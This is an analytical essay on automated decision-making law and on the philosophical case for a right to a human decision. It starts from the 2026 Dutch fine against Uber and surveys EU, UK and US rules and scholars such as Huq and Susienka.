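In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* places the conduct between 2018 and 2022.

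Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. When it flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and the regulator found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

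These decisions met all three conditions of Article 22. Deactivating an account is a decision, and it had a significant effect because drivers lost their income from Uber. It was solely automated because there was a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL. Uber could lawfully have used the software to flag drivers if a person had then decided what to do.

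The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its use of automated decisions. Drivers were entitled to know that software was making decisions about them, the logic behind those decisions and what the consequences could be. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that a notice that an account is no longer active does not meet this duty. A driver who knew only that his account had stopped working could not tell whether to dispute a rating, a route or the use of software.

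Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company described the policies as "discontinued years ago" and pointed to its human reviews and appeals process for drivers. The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped. But Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, so they dispute the facts as well as the size of the fine.

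Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had affected few drivers. It told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't count everyone affected. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of that, and the maximum is 4 per cent. The fine may still be reduced on appeal. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled by courts or was being challenged by companies.

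The regulator's main objection is that a person should have looked at these decisions before they took effect, and an appeal comes too late to fix that. If the software suspends an honest driver on Monday and a reviewer restores his account on Thursday, he has still lost three days' earnings. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which reduces this loss but doesn't remove it.

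### Plans to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new article would list the conditions under which organisations may make decisions by machine alone. An organisation could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against the claim that automation was necessary.

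*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to earlier cases. The study concluded that Uber could more easily argue that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection. It also warns that employers could refuse a worker's request for personal data if the worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company's systems affected them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court upheld their claims. The institute represents the trade union side, but its point about evidence is hard to dismiss because the employer holds nearly all the records.

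National governments have been more cautious than the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working document from April, describes a compromise that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the compromise adds a statement to the preamble that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made without automation. Companies are most likely to rely on the contract exception, so this addition could matter almost as much as a change to the article.

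According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Negotiations between them can begin only then, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act fills part of the gap that Article 22 leaves when a person makes the final decision. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and courts as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override them and stop them, and to make overseers aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

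These duties fall on organisations, and none gives an applicant the right to a human decision. Article 86 does give her the right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if she believes the decision has seriously harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a recruiter made the final decision, so the right covers cases that Article 22 does not.

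She will have to wait, however, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use before then. The postponement did not remove the duties, and a commentary published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, describes the Act's basic structure as intact.

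### Britain

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new rules generally allow organisations to make significant decisions by machine alone, which Article 22 generally prohibited, but strict limits remain for decisions involving especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

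A rejected applicant in Britain who complains may end up with much the same protection as an applicant in the EU whose case falls under the contract exception. The difference is greater for people who do not complain. An EU employer without an exception must have a person consider every rejection, whereas in Britain no one has to look at the application of someone who accepts the rejection or doesn't realise she could challenge it.

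British law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the law that applies to AI "patchy and confused" and asks for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. One of the committee's examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

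### New York and California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use for hiring and promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. For software that selects candidates, the auditor compares groups with this formula:

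impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most often selected group

If the software selects 20 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio measures demographic parity, so a rejected woman could not learn from the audit whether the software had misjudged her application. The law also sets no minimum ratio and gives her no right to a human decision or an explanation.

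The city's rules cover software only if it replaces or outweighs human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several, and gives it no more weight than the others, does not need an audit. As with Article 22, whether the law applies therefore depends on how much the human actually contributes to the decision.

California's privacy regulator has gone further, adopting rules on automated decision-making technology that apply from 1 January 2027. Companies that use the technology for significant decisions must notify people and, on request, explain how it works. People can also opt out, unless the company lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The job seekers surveyed by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt valued an appeal slightly more than an opt-out, so some applicants may not mind having only an appeal.

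The governor signed SB 947, a separate law on employment, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from July 2027. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it to require human oversight when employers use software to discipline or dismiss workers.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

Most of these laws let an organisation avoid the strictest rules by putting a person between the machine and the decision. This is a weakness because the organisation has every reason to use as little of that person's time as the law allows. European data protection authorities anticipated this in 2017, when they wrote that human involvement must not be "a token review". A decision can therefore legally count as solely automated even if a person formally approved it.

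An earlier Dutch case tested this rule, unlike the 2026 fine, where the regulator found that nobody had been involved at all. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud, and this time Uber relied on human reviewers. For three of the drivers, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, because it had not given them a hearing or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. Requiring Uber to prove that its reviewers mattered may have been as important as the test itself, since a driver cannot see what happens inside the company.

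In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when there is reason to. California's rules require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. The court's test and California's rules both require information as well as authority, because a manager who sees only a score has no basis for overruling it.

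None of these tests sets a minimum time for review. A recruiter with eight hours to confirm 960 rejections has 30 seconds for each, which is probably too little to read a CV, even if she is well trained and free to reverse any rejection. A regulator could learn more from her schedule than from her job description. It could also check whether she caught the program's obvious mistakes, which would be a better test than how often she disagreed with it.

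Regulators could soon examine such practices in many companies at once. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, has chosen recruitment as the subject of its coordinated action for 2027. In these actions, authorities in different countries investigate the same subject and combine their findings. They could ask employers for records of who read each application, what that person could see and how long it took. An employer without such records would struggle to prove that anyone read the applications.

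## What would a right to a human decision protect?

Records of who read each application can show that a person took part in a decision, but they are not a reason to require one. The usual reasons are practical: a person might catch a mistake, explain the refusal or hear an appeal. We can test whether there is any other reason by imagining a machine that does all of this well.

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit and a program that is more accurate than any official refuses her claim. She receives a truthful explanation that the benefit is for people who cannot walk 50 metres and her medical records show she can. She appeals to a second program, which has different developers, takes her new evidence into account and can reverse the refusal. It upholds the refusal, and both decisions are correct. If she can still justly complain that no person decided her claim, a right to a human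 decision protects something besides accuracy, explanation and the correction of mistakes.

Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision* (2026). In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the right's purposes, from accuracy to individual dignity, concludes that it has "failed on all counts", and favors looking for other legal means of fostering human agency. But a right can fail in practice and still have a good purpose, so this conclusion does not answer the claimant's question.

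### Huq's argument against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Huq (2020) considers state decisions to give someone a benefit or use force against them, such as decisions about welfare and bail. People choose a program's goal and its training data, so almost every automated decision involves human judgement at some stage. Huq therefore takes the right to mean human judgement after the machine has classified a person. He examines four possible grounds for it and finds that none supports a general right.

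**Accuracy.** Huq argues that nobody has a right to a correct decision. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, even though this means they will convict some innocent people. At most, people can demand a system that keeps mistakes to an acceptable level, and machines often make fewer mistakes than humans. He cites a study of people charged with domestic violence in which about 20 per cent of those whom judges released reoffended, and an algorithm could have cut this to 10 per cent. Both a machine's and a judge's mistakes may fall more heavily on one racial group, and the judge may make more mistakes.

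Taking part in a decision might matter to people even if it cannot change the result. Huq doubts that the law gives participation much weight, since most defendants speak through lawyers. He suspects that the wish to deal with a person is little more than an "aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. There is little sign of that change yet, as the American job seekers whom an AI had already evaluated wanted human involvement almost as much as the other job seekers did.

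Taking part can also change the result. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost the chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake was found only because one person took the trouble to check. Huq accepts that this is troubling, but argues that if everyone the program refused could demand a human review, people it had correctly refused would appeal too. A reviewer cannot always tell them from people who were wrongly refused, and a benefit granted by mistake may not be available for someone in need.

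Huq supports this with evidence from American courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court let federal judges depart from the sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. When probation officers overrode risk scores, predictions became less accurate. Huq would therefore rather improve the system for everyone than review single cases. He adds that new reasons are often irrelevant because many laws fix in advance which facts count.

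**Individual treatment.** People may feel that the state should judge them by their own conduct, not by statistics about others. Huq takes this concern most seriously when a decision assigns blame. To explain why, he gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner is out of the room and relies on those odds to conclude that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past sees that it is. If the screen were not blue, the friend would notice, but the owner would still believe it was.

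Punishment based on evidence like the owner's would not deter anyone, since people would face it whatever they did. But predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, do not need to deter. A machine can also use evidence about the individual, as the program did when it read the claimant's medical records. Huq responds to the idea that the state must always act for stated reasons by noting that it often gives none. The Supreme Court rejects most appeals without explanation, and even Lon Fuller did not think a court necessarily has to give reasons.

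Human decisions might benefit society by slowing the use of state power, or by limiting the advantage that machines give governments and large companies. Huq shares these concerns but thinks an individual right is a weak remedy, because scattered requests for review will not change who holds power. Frequent audits or breaking up large companies might.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. He leaves it to later work to define what due process, privacy and equality would add. He would also keep machines out of decisions that lack good data or involve moral questions. He wrote before language models could discuss moral questions, so the limit on those questions is less clear now than it was in 2020.

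The refused claimant already has everything that Huq's alternative would give her. Whether that is enough depends on her complaint. His strongest arguments are about how often mistakes happen, and she accepts that there was no mistake. His other arguments rely heavily on current law, but a state that often fails to give reasons may be treating people badly. He also rejects only a general right to a human decision, so his argument doesn't rule out a narrower one.

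### A person with a view of her own

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that the law respects people's dignity partly by listening to them. Unlike a derelict house that a council has to deal with, a person has her own view of what she did and of how the rules apply to her, and a tribunal has to take that view into account. Fuller similarly thought that law treats people as responsible agents who can understand rules and answer for breaking them.

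*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with an older version of this idea, Plato's comparison of two ways of practising medicine. One doctor simply cures the patient. The other persuades the patient to cooperate and then cures him, which Plato's characters agree is far better. Both patients recover, so the difference lies in how the doctor deals with them before the cure.

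A program can now explain the 50-metre rule, answer the claimant's questions and respond to her arguments, so it may be able to do what Plato's better doctor does. This is enough if respect requires only that the decision-maker take her view into account. But if respect requires a decision-maker who knows what it is like to need help and be refused, a program probably can't provide it, because there is no good evidence that a program knows this.

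Huq replies that people too easily assume that a human decision is the more dignified one. An official may rank claimants quickly and without much thought, or dislike one of them. The claimant also has to expose her weaknesses to a powerful stranger. Some users of Woebot, a therapy program, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Similarly, human contact aroused stronger feelings of stigma in the European study of debt collection.

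This reply shows that a human decision does not guarantee respect. But an official who gives a claimant three minutes and never looks up also fails Waldron's standard, so his argument counts against much of what human bureaucracies do as well. The claimant's best demand on this ground is for a proper hearing, which she would not get from a right that any official could satisfy by signing a form.

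The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* links dignity to rank. Whoever decides another person's fate ranks above that person, so automated decisions may suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. However, a machine can control people without outranking them, as a traffic light does when it stops a driver. When an agency uses a program to decide a claim, the agency is the claimant's superior, just as it would be if an official made the decision. The claimant has more reason to worry about rank if the agency's staff are not allowed to overrule the program.

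### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be liable to judgement. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. This gives her a reason to be careful, and it means that citizens govern themselves instead of submitting to an outside power. They suggest that courts will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants. The argument would hold even if machines made better decisions by every practical measure.

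Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members come from the public and return to it. Professional decision-makers are often less likely to face the kind of decision they make. An immigration judge is normally a citizen and cannot be deported, and a bank's senior credit officer is unlikely ever to need a high-interest loan. If role-reversibility were a strict requirement, many human decisions would fail it. An official who decides disability claims comes closer than most to meeting it, because anyone can become disabled.

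Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies differently, arguing that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which courts with AI judges might achieve in another way. Role-reversibility may therefore be necessary for democracy only while judges are human.

One such end is to stop people from imposing burdens they will never bear. The people who set a program's rules might gain from refusing a claimant, even though the program itself does not. The requirement could then apply to those people, so that ministers and developers would be subject to the same program as everyone else. This would preserve much of the self-government that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want, but not the moment when an official looks at a claimant and thinks that they could easily have been in each other's place. How much that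 moment is worth depends on whether it changes what the official does, or whether the claimant is owed it regardless.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people are owed a human decision when the matter is serious and the decision-maker already has duties to them, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. The argument relies on what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone deserves as a moral agent. When someone goes to prison for life or loses cover for a life-saving treatment, a person who understands what this means for that particular life must make the decision and communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that a program cannot do it because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability.

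Other philosophers have worried about responsibility gaps, which arise when a machine makes a mistake and nobody can fairly be blamed. Susienka's objection applies even if the decision is correct, so it fits the refused claimant. It also concerns the official who did not decide, because people who stop making hard decisions may lose the ability to make them and may stop asking whether the rules are right. An official who has to tell many claimants that 51 metres is too far might begin to doubt the 50-metre rule. A program could report how many people had just missed the limit, but someone would have to read the report and care about it.

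Susienka thinks a human signature would not be enough, because she expects reviewers to feel strong pressure to agree with the machine. She cites Karen Yeung's warning that reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they barely control.

Susienka's position is hard to apply when the program is better than any official. If the official always endorses the program's answer, the endorsement looks like a formality. If the official sometimes overrules it, the official will usually be wrong, and some claimants will lose benefits they are entitled to. Susienka accepts that people might decide to use AI despite the moral loss. She would let public debate determine where to draw the line, and would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because they had suffered from biased courts.

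The claimant may need only a person who will face her and answer for the decision, even if that person did not make it. A doctor who tells a patient that a biopsy has found cancer usually did not make the diagnosis and does not intend to overrule the laboratory. She can still understand what the result means for him, stay to answer questions and take responsibility for what happens next. An official could do the same for the claimant.

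Susienka would probably find this insufficient, because she also objects to the statistical basis of the decision. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but this is too strong. A patient learns something useful about his own prospects when a surgeon tells him that nine in ten similar patients survive an operation. Her objection is more convincing for decisions that assign blame, where Huq also sees a problem with statistical evidence.

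Large organisations often fail to provide anyone who can answer for a decision, whether or not they use machines. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud because of flawed accounting software. People made all of those decisions, and for years none of them corrected the error. A right to a human decision would not have helped the postmasters unless it had also obliged someone to question the software.

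### Applying a rule and predicting an outcome

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains why comparing a machine with one thoughtful official is misleading. Organisations rarely leave hiring, lending or benefits to one person's judgement. They use formal rules and several staff, partly because individuals are inconsistent and biased. Organisations also explain decisions and hear challenges because nobody can see into an official's mind. The difficulty of understanding humans does not excuse software that removes these safeguards. The claimant's two programs keep them, so they compare well with many real agencies.

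Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also distinguish three forms of automation. The last column of the table is an inference about what each form could take from the person.

| What the machine does | Where the rule comes from | Example | What the person may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies an existing rule | People wrote it | Checking who qualifies for a benefit | The chance to raise a fact that the rule's authors did not foresee |
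| Copies human judgement | The machine infers it from past decisions | Grading essays as teachers would | A judgement of her own work, not an imitation of earlier ones |
| Predicts an outcome | The machine finds patterns in data | Lending to people whose records resemble those of good borrowers | A rule that someone chose and can defend |

The claimant faced the first form. A legislature decided that the benefit was for people who cannot walk 50 metres, and its members can defend or change that limit. Automation also applied the limit equally to everyone, whereas officials might have applied it more loosely to people they liked. Her complaint is therefore weaker than that of a borrower whom a program refuses because of a pattern that no person chose. The only reason anyone can give for counting that pattern against the borrower may be that it predicts well.

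Existing rules can still go wrong when software applies them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded no foot problems for a person with an amputated foot. Any official who saw both the file and the person would have seen that this was absurd, though it was a human assessor who filled in the form. A current system that can read a letter from the claimant might also catch such a mistake, so this objection is more about rigid forms than about machines in general.

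Ebrahimi Afrouzi raises a deeper objection to copied judgement in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), arguing that a judicial decision has to rest on legal reasons and that an AI can predict the right answer without relying on them. A program that had learned to imitate benefits officials might correctly refuse the claimant, but only because her file resembled other refused files. The argument doesn't apply to the program imagined earlier, which gives its true reasons, but it would apply to many real ones.

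### Mercy and discretion

Suppose the claimant can walk 55 metres, but only with so much pain that she spends the next day in bed. The rule does not mention pain. A program that applies it accurately will reject her claim, and a second program that checks the first will produce the same result. An official with discretion could decide that the legislature had not thought of such a case and grant the benefit anyway.

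Lawyers call this power equity. According to *Grounding Equitable Powers*, it traditionally corrects general laws whose authors could not foresee everything, and there are good reasons to give it to judges. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgement, from codified justice, which favours standard rules. They expect AI to move courts towards codified justice because it is cheap and looks impartial. People's values may then change too, so that they stop expecting anyone to consider whether a rule is fair in their case. If so, complaints about automated decisions could fall even if something had been lost.

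Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, go further and argue that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. They link mercy to role-reversibility, because a judge who could have been the defendant can more easily be merciful. An agency could program its system to grant 2 per cent of the claims that just miss the limit, or to grant those where walking causes severe pain. On their view, either change would presumably only replace one rule with another. McCann, in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, also denies that an algorithm exercises discretion. McCann thinks the danger is that it changes the relationships between legislatures, officials and the public in a way that leaves officials with less discretion.

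Huq answers that mercy cannot be the basis of a right because nobody is entitled to it. Nobody is entitled to receive mercy, but people can be entitled to ask for it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon but can still have a right to petition someone with the power to grant one. Likewise, the claimant could ask for a person who is able to make an exception, even if that person would probably refuse.

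A better objection to discretion is that it helps some people more than others. Sentences became less equal when judges gained more freedom, and job applicants who relied on their charm hoped for this kind of advantage. An official moved by the claimant's pain might be less moved by the same pain in someone who described it badly or came from another country. People who value mercy have to accept some of this inequality or limit it, for example by making officials publish their reasons for each exception so that others can rely on them.

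Re and Solow-Niederman consider several responses. Governments could try to build equity into the software, divide the work between people and machines, or develop public systems to compete with private ones. On Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, a review of their article uses football to illustrate the division of work. Video evidence generally settles whether a goal was scored. For possible penalties and sendings-off, the referee treats it only as advice and makes the final decision, because both fairness and the rules matter there.

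A benefits agency could follow the same pattern. Its program would decide whether a claimant can walk 50 metres, and an official would hear only requests for an exception. The official would have time to consider them, and could not take a benefit away from anyone the program had approved. This would give the claimant less than a right to a human decision on her whole claim, but she could ask the official for an exception, which her two accurate programs cannot grant because they can only apply the rule.

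### Is a feeling of unfairness a reason in itself?

The claimant may still feel badly treated after the official has refused to make an exception. Her feeling could matter simply because it is unpleasant. If automated decisions make people less happy, that is a cost, whether or not they are right to mind. An agency that cared only about claimants' well-being would use officials if:

v > d × L

Here v is the extra well-being that a claimant gets from a human decision, d is the official's error rate minus the program's, and L is the well-being that a claimant loses from a mistake. Suppose that a claimant loses 100 units from a mistake and that officials make two more mistakes than the program in every hundred claims. A human decision is then worth having only if it gives the average claimant more than 2 extra units. As the program improves, d rises and the human decision has to provide a larger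 benefit. The research on procedural utility provides only thin evidence that v is above zero.

The formula also doesn't show that everyone gains a little from meeting an official while a few people lose a benefit they need. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions in 2018, which Huq reports were far less successful at finding them. Even if the change reassured residents, it left some of them with defective pipes. An opt-out would be fairer in this respect, at least for benefits, because the claimants who most wanted an official would bear the extra risk.

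A feeling of unfairness can also be evidence that something is wrong. People often sense an injustice before they can explain it, and moral philosophers regularly rely on such reactions. But these reactions are good evidence only to the extent that they depend on what matters morally and not on irrelevant details.

By that standard, the experimental results are mixed. The university employees who disliked being reduced to numbers, even by a human team, were responding to a real feature of the procedure. But fairness ratings also depend on whether people got what they wanted, and an algorithm's name and cartoon face influenced the country club's applicants.

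Intuitions about the perfect program may be unreliable because people may not believe it is perfect. In the bail experiment, people doubted the algorithm's accuracy even after reading that it was very accurate. Readers who feel that the claimant is missing something may likewise be imagining a program that could have made a mistake about her. Their unease would then be good evidence about ordinary machines but poor evidence about the perfect program. Philosophers who find the right to a human decision intuitive are no less prone to this error than anyone else.

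Feelings of unfairness can also be easily removed without making the decision fairer. When a company did not reveal who had decided, customers reacted as if a person had. An agency could therefore spare a claimant's feelings by signing the program's letter with an invented official's name. This would solve the problem if only her feelings mattered, but most people would say that the agency had wronged her by lying, whatever they thought of the refusal. Conversely, a claimant may feel insulted because a woman refused his claim, but few people would think this entitles him to have a man decide it.

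Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She takes this as a reason to ask how people came to distrust politicians so much, not as a reason to replace them. Polls in which people reject automated decisions should also lead us to ask why. People may object because such decisions wrong them, because they had a bad experience with an earlier system, or because their beliefs about computers are outdated.

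Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that most institutions cannot work well unless people believe the institutions broadly share society's values, and that people who see power over them as illegitimate find ways to resist it. An agency whose claimants distrust even an accurate program therefore has a practical reason to introduce it slowly and let outsiders test it. But a right based only on that distrust would disappear once people stopped minding, even if they stopped only because the agency got better at reassuring them.
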